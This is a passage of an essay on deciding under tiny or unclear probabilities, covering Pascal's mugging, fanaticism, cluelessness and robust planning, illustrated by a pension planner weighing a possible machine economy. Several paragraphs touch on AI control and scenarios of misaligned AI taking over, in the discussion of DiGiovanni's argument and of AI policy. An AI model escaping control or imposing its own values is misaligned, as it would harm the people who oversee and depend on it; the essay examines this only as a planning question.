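The simplest defence against the mugger is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in a 1714 letter, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it more recently. Monton calls it Nicolausian discounting. A threshold of one in a billion would let Pascal refuse the mugger and still let the planner insure against a transformed economy.

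Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that the simple rule of ignoring any outcome whose probability is below a threshold fails, because every outcome is improbable if described finely enough. Suppose you have an even chance of ten more years of happy life. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. If you ignore each of them, you ignore the whole ten years.

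They repair the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extremes, except to break ties. With a threshold of one in a billion, a person ignores the best outcomes whose combined probability is below that, and likewise the worst. This works for the ten happy years, but it has the strange implication that a gamble with a probability just below the threshold of creating 10^80 good lives is no better than one with a probability just above it of creating a single good life.

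Thresholds also cause trouble when many people use them. Suppose a company has 10,000 chemical plants, each with a one in 20,000 chance of a deadly leak this year. If every manager ignores risks below one in 10,000, none of them takes precautions. Yet if leaks at different plants are independent, the chance of at least one is about 39 per cent. The company could apply the threshold to the combined risk from all its plants, but then someone has to decide which risks to combine, and a government might group them differently.

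Nobody has found a natural threshold below which a probability can be ignored. One possible basis is the long run, since people who maximise expected value usually come out ahead over many gambles. But someone who took a one in a quadrillion gamble every day would wait almost three trillion years, on average, for a single win. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) looks for a principled threshold by asking when a probability is so small that it violates an assumption implicit in expected utility theory, but describes its answer as still a little arbitrary.

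### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas argue that the difficulty goes beyond thresholds. In their example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. You accept, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999², then 1,000 years with probability 0.999³, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by one part in a thousand.

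| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 4,603 | 10^4,603 | 1% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks like a bargain, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas show that there are only three ways to rank the tickets:

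- A timid person refuses at some point, and would refuse however many years the devil offered, because she won't accept even a slight fall in the probability.
- A reckless person accepts every trade, and would give up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one.
- A person with non-transitive preferences thinks each ticket better than the one before, but doesn't think the last better than the first.

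If a large enough prize can always make up for a slight fall in probability, then a series of options, each better than the one before, leads from a guaranteed prize to a minute chance of a bigger one. If "better than" is transitive, the last option is better than the first. To avoid that conclusion, a person must deny either that every step is an improvement or that "better than" is transitive.

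The most natural way to be timid is to say that value has an upper limit. If ten billion happy years are already almost as good as any number of years could be, the devil soon has nothing worthwhile to offer, and neither does the mugger. But an upper limit also makes people absurdly cautious about gambles with ordinary odds. Suppose a fair coin gives you ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second fair coin gives you 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Near the upper limit, the extra years may be worth less than avoiding the extra second of misery, in which case you should choose the first coin.

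Timidity can also lead people to bet on long shots, which it was supposed to prevent. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report that life has always been good, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the historians are right, the world's value is already close to the upper limit, so helping everyone alive adds almost nothing to it. If the conspiracy theory is true, the world's value is far below the limit, so helping people can add much more. The citizens may therefore have to reject a policy that would almost certainly help everybody in favor of one that would help only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

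### Following expected value anyway

Wilkinson accepts the reckless answer in *In defence of fanaticism*. He defines fanaticism as preferring a tiny probability of a large enough value to a guaranteed modest one, and he argues that every way of avoiding it is worse.

A person who isn't fanatical must turn down attractive trades like the devil's. She must also either rank lotteries with the same structure inconsistently or let tiny differences in probability change her choices enormously.

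Wilkinson adds that her decisions may depend on events she can't affect. For example, if value has an upper limit, how close the world is to that limit depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. An archaeologist's discovery could then change whether a charity should take a gamble today. Finally, she may refuse to rank two options even though she already knows which she would prefer if she learned more.

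The reckless answer also has serious problems. Imagine a lottery with a 1/2 chance of a prize worth 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of one worth 4, a 1/8 chance of one worth 8, and so on forever. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. On the reckless view, someone who wins any prize, however large, should be willing to swap it for a new ticket. The ticket is then better than every prize it could win, which seems impossible. Beckstead and Thomas prove that a similar problem arises for every reckless view unless its defender gives up another principle, one that Beckstead and Thomas find even harder to doubt. They also show that a reckless person should prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward, as in Pascal's original wager.

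There may be a middle position. According to a summary of *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Christian Tarsney rejects the requirement to avoid fanaticism but does not accept fanaticism itself. In the position he defends, a person has no settled preference between some long shots and some safe options, much as someone with a credal set may be unable to compare two bets.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel goes further in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), suggesting that formal decision theory breaks down at such extremes. He thinks people can rationally disregard its results below some vague level of probability. Richard Chappell objected in the comments that informal judgement doesn't avoid the problem, since anyone disposed to answer all of the devil's offers will be timid, reckless or non-transitive. Schwitzgebel replied that he could reasonably refuse to commit in advance to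 answers for all of them.

Schwitzgebel's reply suits the planner better than a philosopher who wants a complete theory. The devil example will never arise for her, and her disputed probabilities lie mostly between 0.1 and 30 per cent, where ordinary precautions can be worth considering on any of these views. She faces tiny probabilities when someone asks her to fund a minute change in the fate of all future people.

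### Correcting unreliable estimates

A claim of enormous value should also make people wonder whether the estimate is right. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue in a scene in which a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his calculations. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described a way to do this in 2011.

Suppose a donor measures how much good projects do on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary, is 1. If they follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, about two-thirds of them score between −1 and 1. Someone then presents a project with an estimated score of 10. If errors in the estimate also follow a bell curve, the donor should correct it to

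estimate / (1 + error²)

where "error" is the standard deviation of the estimate's errors. If the error is 1, the score falls from 10 to 5. If it is 10, the score falls to 10/101, or about 0.1. The correction is severe because the donor's knowledge of other projects is much more reliable than the estimate.

A bigger claim can lower what the donor should expect. Suppose the error is always as large as the estimate, which is plausible when someone has little more than a guess. She should then expect 0.5 from a claimed score of 1, 0.1 from a claimed 10, and one millionth from a claimed million. The mugger gains nothing by raising his offer, so the donor doesn't need a threshold below which she ignores small probabilities.

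This protection comes largely from the bell curve's very thin tails. Under the donor's prior, the chance that a project really scores 10 or more is less than one in 10^23, so she has almost ruled out an extraordinary project before looking at it.

The bell curve is a good model when a result is the sum of many small independent influences. The results of many projects are better modeled as a product, such as the number of people reached times the benefit to each times the chance of success. The Uncertain Future explains that multiplying many independent factors leads to a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the result follows a bell curve. Very large values are much more common under this distribution than under a bell curve.

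Suppose the donor's prior for how much good a project does has a median of 1, and one standard deviation is a factor of ten up or down. She receives an estimate of one million that is typically wrong by a factor of ten. She combines the two on a logarithmic scale and gets a median of 1,000 and an expected value of about 3,800. She has cut the claim by a factor of more than 250, but the project still looks outstanding. If the estimate were typically wrong by a factor of 1,000, the median would fall to about 4.

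The correction also requires a record of comparable projects. GiveWell can compare one health charity with many others, but a donor who wants to influence a singularity has no such record, so the prior that largely determines her result is itself disputed. Karnofsky's method gives her good reason to distrust an impressive estimate based on guesses, but the size of the discount depends on the prior distribution she chose.

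### When the argument behind a tiny probability may be wrong

Estimates of tiny probabilities can also be unreliable. Before the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, started up in 2008, some people feared its collisions might destroy the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been striking the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg used this case to argue that a calculated risk can be no firmer than the argument behind it. If X is the disaster and A is the claim that the safety argument is sound, the full probability is

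P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A sceptic who says "one in a million" has to make the same allowance for mistakes. A safety report usually gives only P(X|A), the risk if the argument is sound.

Suppose, for illustration, that physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion, and that there is a one in 1,000 chance their argument contains a serious mistake.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Full probability of disaster |
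|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

In the first row, the full risk is 10,000 times the calculated one. Multiplying the full risk by eight billion lives gives an expected loss of 80,000 lives, while the physicists' own figure gives eight. In the last row, the possible mistake makes no difference.

The formula is therefore a reason to distrust near-zero estimates, but it doesn't show that the collider was dangerous. A mistake in a proof of safety only takes people back to what they would have believed without the proof, and most physics experiments don't threaten the planet. A critic who wants to stop the collider has to give a reason for choosing the first row over the last.

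A second safety argument can lower the estimated risk further. Cosmic rays also strike very dense stars, which should be more vulnerable than the Earth to some of the feared effects, and those stars survive. If two safety arguments each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if both rely on the same theory, that chance may be much closer to one in 1,000.

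This correction raises very small probabilities, while Karnofsky's lowers very large estimates of benefit. A careful planner can use both. She should not accept "one in a billion" as the chance of a transformed economy just because she read it in a clever paper, and she should be equally wary of a consultant's claim that a £10,000 donation will save a trillion future lives.

### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

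Bostrom has proposed a simpler rule of thumb for decisions with so much at stake, which he calls "maxipok". The rule is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster.

He defends it by pointing to how many people could live in the future. If humanity could go on to have 10^16 more lives, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is worth ten billion lives in expectation, more than the number of people alive today. He thinks the differences between acceptable futures are usually too small by comparison to guide action.

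The rule sorts outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable, so someone who follows it doesn't have to say how good a distant future would be. It also protects her from some muggers. If one more year of happy life counts as acceptable, she will refuse the devil's first trade, because it lowers her chance of an acceptable outcome from 100 to 99.9 per cent.

But she would refuse it even if the devil offered a billion years, so the rule is an extreme form of timidity. Suppose one policy gives humanity a 90 per cent chance of a barely acceptable future, and another gives it an 89.9 per cent chance of a flourishing one. The rule requires governments to choose the first. A pension scheme that followed the rule would spend every spare pound on slightly improving its chance of paying the minimum, and would never raise anyone's pension.

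The rule can also require fanatical sacrifices. Taken literally, it favours lowering the risk of existential disaster by one in 10^30 over curing malaria, if curing malaria had no effect on that risk. Bostrom can reply that a rule of thumb isn't meant for such cases, but he then needs to say how small a reduction in risk has to be before ordinary goods outweigh it. That again raises the problem of where to set a threshold.

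Critics can also question the 10^16 lives. If humanity faces a 10 per cent risk of extinction in every century, surviving this one brings an average of only nine more, so a small reduction in today's risk is worth far less than it is in Bostrom's argument. A defender might answer that there is a 1 per cent chance of reaching a permanently safe future that lasts ten million centuries, which alone adds 100,000 centuries to the average. A 1 per cent probability is not tiny, but both it and the ten million centuries are guesses, and the result is the kind of large, poorly supported estimate that Karnofsky's correction would shrink.

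## Planning when the odds and the effects of acting are both unclear

The pension planner still has no agreed probability for a transformed economy, but she can ask how precise a probability her choice requires. Say she is comparing three designs for her 40-year scheme. She can ignore the possibility and invest as if the economy will go on much as before. She can hedge by keeping the ordinary design but holding a wider mix of assets and giving the trustees power to change contributions quickly. Or she can commit and build the whole scheme around a machine economy. She scores each design by how well it would serve the members.

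| Design | Ordinary future | Radical future |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the possibility | 100 | 0 |
| Hedge | 98 | 60 |
| Commit fully | 70 | 80 |

If p is the probability of the radical future, the expected scores are

100 − 100p for ignoring it, 98 − 38p for hedging, and 70 + 10p for committing fully.

Hedging beats ignoring when p is above 2/62, or about 3.2 per cent, and beats committing fully when p is below 28/48, or about 58 per cent, so an adviser who says 5 per cent and one who says 50 per cent should both recommend the hedged design. Davidson's preferred starting chances for AGI research implied a probability of 3.6 to 19 per cent over the next 40 years. If the planner uses those figures for a transformed economy, hedging is the best option across the whole range.

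A rough range of probabilities isn't always enough to decide whether to hedge. At 0.2 per cent, the lowest probability Nielsen considered reasonable, ignoring the possibility scores 99.8 and hedging only 97.9. A planner whose range runs from 0.2 to 20 per cent therefore gets no clear answer. She may find it easier to look for a hedge that sacrifices less in the ordinary future than to look for a better probability. If hedging lowered the score in that future by a tenth of a point instead of two points, it would be worthwhile at any probability above 0.17 per cent.

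The scores matter as much as the probabilities. If the hedge were worth only 20 in a machine economy, she would need to give that economy a probability above 9 per cent to justify hedging. She has much less evidence for the 60 in her table than for the 98, because nobody has run a pension scheme in a machine economy.

### A precaution that might backfire

Her hedge might fail, or even do harm. One way to prepare for a machine economy is to buy shares in the companies building the machines, so that members gain if machines take over most work. But a government facing mass unemployment might tax those gains away. Money from pension funds might also help companies build dangerous systems before anyone knows how to control them.

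Let the hedge score 60 in the radical future if it helps and −60 if it backfires, and let q be the probability that it helps. It then beats ignoring the possibility only if

q > 0.5 + (1 − p) / 60p

If the probability of the radical future (p) is 10 per cent, the hedge is better than doing nothing only if its probability of helping (q) is above 65 per cent. If p is 30 per cent, q has to be above 54 per cent. If the hedge is as likely to backfire as to help, it is no better than doing nothing, however high p is. Showing convincingly that a radical future is coming therefore does not by itself justify any particular way of preparing.

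### Lenman's argument

Philosophers call people clueless when they have no adequate basis for judging whether an act's total consequences are better or worse than those of the alternative. James Lenman made the problem well known in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), where he used it to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences.

MIT's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* summarize Lenman's argument against consequentialism. Many acts, including most of the morally important ones, affect which people are later born. Those people affect others in turn, so the consequences spread without limit and nobody can trace them. The consequences we foresee are a tiny fraction of the total. If rightness depends on actual consequences, we can hardly ever tell whether someone acted rightly, even when Hitler started the Holocaust.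 But we can plainly tell that Hitler acted wrongly, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

The effects of an act reach further than most people expect. Greaves's *Cluelessness* gives the example of stopping to help an old lady across the road. You and she then reach every later point on your journeys at slightly different times, which delays or speeds up other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. Everything the child goes on to do, good or bad, is then partly a result of your stopping.

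The effects of stopping to help the old lady don't fade with time, because the number of people whose existence depends on it grows with each generation. The good and bad effects will partly cancel out, but Greaves points out that the total of many independent effects tends to drift away from zero, by an amount that grows with the square root of their number. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit, the total is on average about 80 units from zero after 10,000 effects and about 800 after a million, which is far more than helping the old lady is worth.

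Greaves nevertheless thinks that cases like this, which she calls simple cluelessness, are harmless. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is a parallel story in which walking past her does. Neither is more plausible, so you should give them equal credence. They then cancel out when you compare the expected values of helping and walking past, which leaves only the benefit you can foresee.

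This reply relies on the principle of indifference, which gave the planner contradictory answers when she tried to divide up the future. Greaves answers that the contradictions refute only the unrestricted version. Medical statisticians commonly start from a flat prior, and few people ignore a doctor's advice because of it. The stories about the old lady also come in matching pairs, which makes equal credence look much less arbitrary than it did for a list of possible futures. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes the distinction between simple cases and harder ones, and concludes that cluelessness is more of a problem than Greaves believes.

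Other replies to Lenman defend consequentialism more directly. According to the MIT notes, a life doesn't become less valuable because other lives may be at stake. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a forum essay with the same title as Lenman's paper, argues that high stakes we can't see don't undermine ordinary judgements of expected value. In *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, Dorsey (2012) compares Lenman's argument to scepticism about knowledge. He thinks that if doubts about whether we can know the world don't show that there is no real world, doubts about whether we can know the consequences don't show that consequentialism is false.

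Dorsey's reply may save the theory, but it doesn't help anyone choose. *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) is more practical. It argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so people have good reason to follow strategies based on those patterns even though they can't trace the effects of any single act. The planner could use this argument to defend diversification, which has a long record, but she has no such record for strategies that prepare for a machine economy.

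She might also narrow what counts as a consequence. If an AI company misuses the money she invests, she could say that the harm is the company's doing and not hers. The MIT notes mention this reply, because in ordinary speech we often don't count the results of someone else's free choice as consequences of our own actions. But the notes express doubt that it fits the spirit of consequentialism. Our reasons for relieving a famine don't seem to depend on whether a corrupt government or a drought caused it.

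### When the reasons point both ways

The case of the planner's AI shares differs from that of the old lady because the possible effects don't come in matching pairs. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness and gives three conditions for it: we have some reasons to think one act's unforeseeable consequences would tend to be substantially better than another's, we have other reasons to think they would tend to be substantially worse, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

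Her main example is a charity that gives out antimalarial bednets. Charity evaluators have good data on how many deaths of children under five the nets prevent, and by that measure the charity does very well. But saving children also changes the size of the population for generations, because the children grow up and have children, and parents may have fewer children when more of them survive. The total effect may be much larger than the direct benefit, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. Governments may also do less for public health if foreign donors pay for it. None of these arguments has an exact counterpart on the other side that would cancel it.

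Greaves explores the idea that someone in this position has a credal set in which different probability functions make different acts best. A permissive decision rule then allows any of those acts, so the choice resembles that of Buridan's ass, which starved because it couldn't choose between two equally good options. But most people happily pick one of two equally good options, whereas a large donation with unclear effects makes them uneasy. A strict rule instead forbids every option. Greaves finds a third view more promising, on which it is indeterminate whether each option is permissible. A donor who wants to do what is permissible then has no settled fact to follow.

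Greaves is tentative about this. She allows that a rational person may have to settle on a precise credence, in which case there is nothing special left to explain. She also notes that decisions about going to war, raising taxes, choosing a degree or giving up caffeine meet the same three conditions. If every such decision paralysed someone, we would think something was wrong with them. The donor's unease may be excessive too, or it may have a cause that the three conditions leave out.

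The comparison with everyday choices is only partly reassuring for the planner. People choosing a degree can ask earlier graduates how it went, and a government raising taxes can study countries that did so before. These records limit the arbitrariness without removing it, but the planner has nothing similar for an economy run by machines.

### Judging a revolution in advance

*Technological revolutions* (Bostrom, 2007) describes why a technological revolution is hard to judge when it is just beginning. Its long-term effects are unpredictable, and it is hard to say what role human agency plays in bringing it about. A revolution can also change culture, and perhaps even human nature, as well as material conditions.

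The last of these affects the planner's table. She scored the hedge at 60 based on what pensioners want today, mainly a secure income. People in a machine economy might care much less about income than about having something useful to do, or might want things she would find strange. She then has to decide whose preferences the scores should reflect, and she could not settle that with a better economic forecast.

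*Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006) suggests imagining how people would have assessed earlier revolutions at the time. When people took up farming about 11,000 years ago, the population exploded while nutrition and quality of life declined, at least at first. Someone who had studied the first farmers' diets might have advised against farming, but the denser population eventually led to much faster cultural and technological development. Printing helped bring about the Renaissance, the Reformation and the scientific revolution, but later presses also mass-produced *Mein Kampf*.

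The piece suggests that such comparisons would make people more modest about predicting long-term effects and draw attention to effects that assessors tend to overlook, such as changes in the balance of power, people's preferences, population size and what other inventions become possible. It recommends paying more attention to the institutions that gather information and make decisions. For the planner, that might mean spending less effort on guessing the future value of AI shares and more on making sure her trustees would notice a change and could respond. But adapting still depends on prediction, as Bostrom told Crow and Sarewitz.

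Experience can also justify a rule that looks wrong in a particular case. Bostrom's example is the convention against ad hominem arguments in science. A scientist's funding, honesty and biases affect how far others should trust her claims, so the convention excludes useful evidence. He suggests that people accept it because discussions without it tend to turn into feuds. A pension scheme might forbid its managers to put more than 5 per cent of the fund into one industry, however good the argument for an exception sounds. This protects members against persuasive but mistaken arguments, though the experience behind the rule comes from ordinary markets.

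Even a careful assessment can point the wrong way. In *Crucial considerations*, Bostrom imagines someone following a compass who notices that its magnet has come loose, so the needle may be pointing in a completely different direction. Walking more carefully would not have helped. The planner would be in the same position if she spent years refining her estimate of AI companies' profits and then realised that a government might take them.

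### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

So far the planner has at least been able to list the arguments on each side. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that possibilities nobody has thought of make the problem much worse. He is writing for people who want to do the most good for everyone, however distant in space or time. He proposes that they compare two plans as follows:

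1. List the possible outcomes that people have thought of, and add a "catch-all" for everything else.
2. Break each outcome into more specific versions. "Misaligned AI takes over", for instance, might mean that humans get nothing or that they keep 1 per cent of the reachable universe.
3. Give each version a value, and consider many ways of dividing the probability between the versions. One might be 80 per cent to 20 per cent and another the reverse.
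4. Calculate the expected value of both plans under every division, and call one plan better only if it comes out ahead under all of them.

If the two versions in step 2 were worth 0 and 10, the outcome would be worth 2 under the first division and 8 under the second, so nobody could say whether it was better or worse than an outcome worth 5.

The catch-all is harder still to value, because people don't discover possibilities at random. They notice the ones that interest them or that their friends discuss, and people who like to take action may think more readily of reasons for it. In DiGiovanni's example, a supporter of a campaign for the welfare of digital minds learns that the campaign might help dangerous AI systems win people's sympathy and so gain power. That gives her one more reason for doubt, but she also has to decide whether it should make her more pessimistic about the effects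 she hasn't discovered, and by how much.

He applies the method to AI control, the attempt to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they have bad aims. He supposes that work on it could change the probability that rogue AIs permanently impose their values by anywhere from −2 to +1 percentage points, and the probability that benevolent humans do so by −0.5 to +1 percentage points. He says he made these numbers up to show that nobody has grounds for narrower ranges. If a future shaped by benevolent humans were worth 100 units more than any other, the expected value of the work would be anywhere from −0.5 to +1 units.

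DiGiovanni distinguishes two ways such a plan can fail. First, the outcome it aims for may not be better overall. Second, the plan may not achieve that outcome, for instance because control methods make AI companies complacent, or it may achieve it but cause greater harm elsewhere. People who have checked for one failure easily forget the other. The planner's hedge could fail in both ways, because owning AI shares might not protect members' incomes, and members might need something else.

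DiGiovanni concludes that concern for the total good gives altruists no reason to prefer any strategy to another, and that they should suspend judgement about which is better in that respect. People would still have other reasons to act, such as promises, honesty and duties to particular people. The planner's main duty is to her members, and DiGiovanni accepts that unawareness matters much less for local goals. A donor who wants to improve the whole future can't limit the problem in this way.

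One objection is that unknown effects should cancel out in expectation, since we have no idea whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing this is different from having equally strong reasons to expect either. Learning of one unexpected danger should change a person's view of the dangers still unknown, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if her view always stayed exactly balanced. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes perfect symmetry, but it doesn't show how wide the range of estimates should be, and his conclusion requires a range wide enough to include both gains and losses.

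Critics also point out that people have to choose something, and that forecasters who make precise guesses do better than chance on hard political questions. But having to choose doesn't by itself give people a reason for what they choose. Forecasters have shown their skill on questions that could later be scored, but nobody will ever be able to score an act's total effect on the future.

A more practical reply is that the argument for cluelessness might be wrong, in which case an altruist's best guess has some value. If the argument is right, acting on that guess doesn't reduce the total good, so she may as well act on it. This reply works well when she has no other reason to choose differently. It is much weaker when her guess requires a large sacrifice or a broken promise, because those drawbacks are real even if nobody can judge the benefit.

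A 2026 competition for replies to DiGiovanni's argument attracted 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Elliott Thornley won with an essay that uses "third actions and mixed actions" against the argument, and Magnus Vinding shared second place with one on "degrees of justification". According to *Results*, the judges saw some promise in the winning approaches but had not significantly changed their minds, and they withheld an extra prize of up to $50,000. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so their verdict is weak evidence that no good reply exists.

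### Robust decision making

Some planners try to reduce their dependence on forecasts by looking for a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across many different futures. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, then at the RAND Corporation, set out a way to find one in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Applied to the pension scheme, robust decision making would go roughly as follows:

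1. The planner writes down what she can decide, what she can't control, how she thinks the two interact, and how she will judge the results.
2. A computer generates a large number of futures. If she varies five things, such as wages, lifespans and the date of a transformation, and gives each of them four possible values, she gets 1,024 futures.
3. The computer tests every plan in every future and records its regret, meaning how far the plan falls short of the best plan for that future.
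4. She looks for the futures in which a promising plan does badly, and for what they have in common.
5. She changes the plan to deal with that weakness, often by letting it adapt to events, and tests it again.
6. She compares the plans that remain, and asks how probable the bad futures would have to be before she should prefer a different one.

In her original table, the largest regret is 80 for ignoring the possibility, 30 for committing fully and 20 for hedging. The hedge looks robust, but in the fourth step she might find that one version of it fails whenever governments tax AI companies heavily. She then divides the radical future in two and compares a hedge of AI shares with one of a wider mix of assets.

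| Plan | Ordinary future | Machines enrich shareholders | Governments tax the gains | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the possibility | 100 | 0 | 0 | 85 |
| Hedge with AI shares | 98 | 85 | 35 | 45 |
| Hedge with varied assets | 98 | 60 | 60 | 25 |
| Commit fully | 70 | 80 | 80 | 30 |

If the two kinds of machine economy are equally likely, the hedges have the same expected score. But the varied hedge doesn't depend on that assumption, and its largest regret is only slightly more than half that of the AI shares.

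This method still depends on probability, because the planner must judge which scenarios are likely enough to put on her list. If she picks the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest, she will hedge even if the chance of a machine economy is one in a billion, as long as that economy is on the list. Choosing the plan with the best worst case also avoids assigning probabilities, but it would make her commit fully, because full commitment never scores below 70. She needs a reason to prefer one rule to the other.

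She might instead count the futures in which each plan does acceptably well, but this treats all 1,024 as equally likely, so the result again depends on how she divides up the future. The sixth step uses probability more openly, and she only has to judge whether it is above or below some threshold.

The computer also can't test a plan against dangers that nobody has put into the model, and the 1,024 futures don't include DiGiovanni's catch-all. If she had not thought of governments taxing the gains, the AI shares would have passed every test.

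### Paying for information

If a decision depends on something unknown, the planner can try to find it out. When the radical future has a probability of 10 per cent, hedging has an expected score of 94.2. A perfect forecast would let her ignore that future when it wasn't coming and commit fully when it was. This would raise her expected score to 98, so the forecast would be worth up to 3.8 points. It would be worth 0.8 points at a probability of 1 per cent and 7.4 points at 30 per cent. She should therefore be willing to give up half a point for a perfect forecast if her probability is anywhere in that range.

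Real forecasts are worth much less. A study might give a warning in 80 per cent of the cases where a radical future is coming and in 10 per cent of those where it isn't. A warning would raise her probability from 10 to 47 per cent, and she would still hedge. Only a reassuring result would change her plan, because it would lower her probability to 2.4 per cent, too low for hedging to be worthwhile. The study is worth about 0.4 points, all from the money she saves by dropping the hedge after a reassuring result.

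A weaker study might not be worth buying. If it gave a warning in 50 per cent of the radical cases and 30 per cent of the ordinary ones, her probability would rise to about 16 per cent after a warning and fall to about 7 per cent without one. She would hedge in either case, so she would have no financial reason to buy the study.

She may gain more from learning what her precaution would do. If the AI shares are equally likely to score 60 or −60 in a radical future, she shouldn't buy them. If that future has a 10 per cent probability, finding out which score the shares would get is worth 2.1 points, even if she learns nothing more about whether that future is coming. To calculate any of these figures, she still needs a probability for the radical future and an estimate of how often each study would mislead her, although a rough range may be enough.

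### Keeping options open and setting triggers

The planner could also wait, as long as she can still change course later. This is valuable when the alternative is hard to reverse. She can't easily take back a promise to pay members a fixed pension for life, but a clause that lets the trustees review the promise every five years costs little now and could save the scheme later.

Suppose she gives up one point to be able to switch to the machine-economy design at short notice. She would score 99 in an ordinary future and, in a radical one, 75 with enough warning and 0 without it. If the radical future has a probability of 10 per cent, this plan beats hedging only if the chance of a timely warning is above 68 per cent. The case for keeping options open therefore depends on how abrupt she expects the change to be, and doing so gives little protection against a transformation that takes weeks.

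She can't count on her trustees to recognise when to act. By then they may have got used to each small change, or may be reluctant to admit that the old plan has failed. She can commit them beforehand by setting a trigger, which specifies a measurement, a level, the action that follows and the person responsible. She might decide, for example, that if the share of people in rich countries who have or want a job falls by five percentage points within three years, the trustees must review all the scheme's investments within six months.

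The alarm level has to allow for how long the response will take. If changing the investments takes two years, an alarm one year before the transformation is too late. Early signs of a self-sustaining loop in AI research may also be hard to see.

False alarms can do as much damage as missed warnings. With an 80 per cent chance of a timely warning and no false alarms, the plan to wait and switch has an expected score of 95.1, which is better than the hedge. If a false alarm also made her switch in one ordinary future in ten, and she lost 30 points each time, the score would fall to 92.4 and the hedge would be better.

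She can reduce the damage by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. If she starts from 10 per cent, full commitment becomes the best design only after a sign that is about 13 times as likely in a radical future as in an ordinary one. A sign that is eight times as likely justifies only a hedge. A recession could also push people out of the labour force, so she would have to check how often the trigger would have gone off in past recessions. Choosing the trigger's level therefore requires a judgement about probabilities, but she makes it in advance, when she can discuss it calmly and others can check it.

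### Resilience, scenarios and the means to slow down

Governments face similar choices about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor, who objected to basing policy on estimates of extinction risk, argue for resilience in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They want society to get better at withstanding and recovering from harm, for instance through stronger computer security and better accident reporting. They prefer this to trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, which they think would make society more fragile by concentrating power and creating single points of failure.

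Much of this would also be useful in an ordinary future. A hospital with good computer security, for example, is safer from human criminals as well as from machines. But resilience works only against harms from which society can recover. Relying on it alone doesn't require an exact probability of extinction, but it does assume either that unrecoverable disasters are very unlikely or that many ordinary defences would together provide enough protection against them.

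The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, considers scenarios for the next few years that range from a slowdown in AI progress to a sharp acceleration. Officials can test their plans against these scenarios, much as the planner uses her list of futures, and immediately rule out a school curriculum or a power grid that makes sense only if progress slows down. But the range doesn't settle how much to spend on each scenario, and if officials plan only for the middle of it, they are back to relying on a single forecast.

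*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, calls for the means to slow the development of AI. This would give planners the option to slow down without committing them to do so. People who disagree about the probability of disaster could both support creating that option, as long as it takes few resources and both can imagine evidence that would make them want to use it.

Its value depends on someone noticing the danger in time and using the power well. If governments can't agree on a trigger, they may never use it, or may use it for the wrong reasons, such as protecting established companies from new competitors. Building it could also backfire in the way DiGiovanni describes, if companies took more risks because they expected someone else to stop them.

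| Proposal | What it needs to be true | Cost if the future is ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Society can recover from the harm | Spending on defences, many of them useful anyway |
| Planning for a range of scenarios | The range includes the futures that matter | Some plans that nobody uses |
| The means to slow development | Someone notices in time and uses the power well | New powers that officials might misuse, and delays after false alarms |

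A government could adopt all three. They conflict mainly when it commits fully to one, for example if officials with the power to slow development used it to ban the open release of AI models permanently. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that such a ban weakens the defences that resilience depends on.

### When preparation harms the ordinary future

If the planner commits fully and the economy never changes much, she loses 30 points. Her members could then face higher contributions, smaller pensions or both, and those with low incomes would find it hardest to make up the difference. A government can cause similar harm on a larger scale. If a health service stops training radiologists because it expects machines to read every scan, and the machines turn out to need supervision, patients will face a shortage of radiologists until the service can train more.

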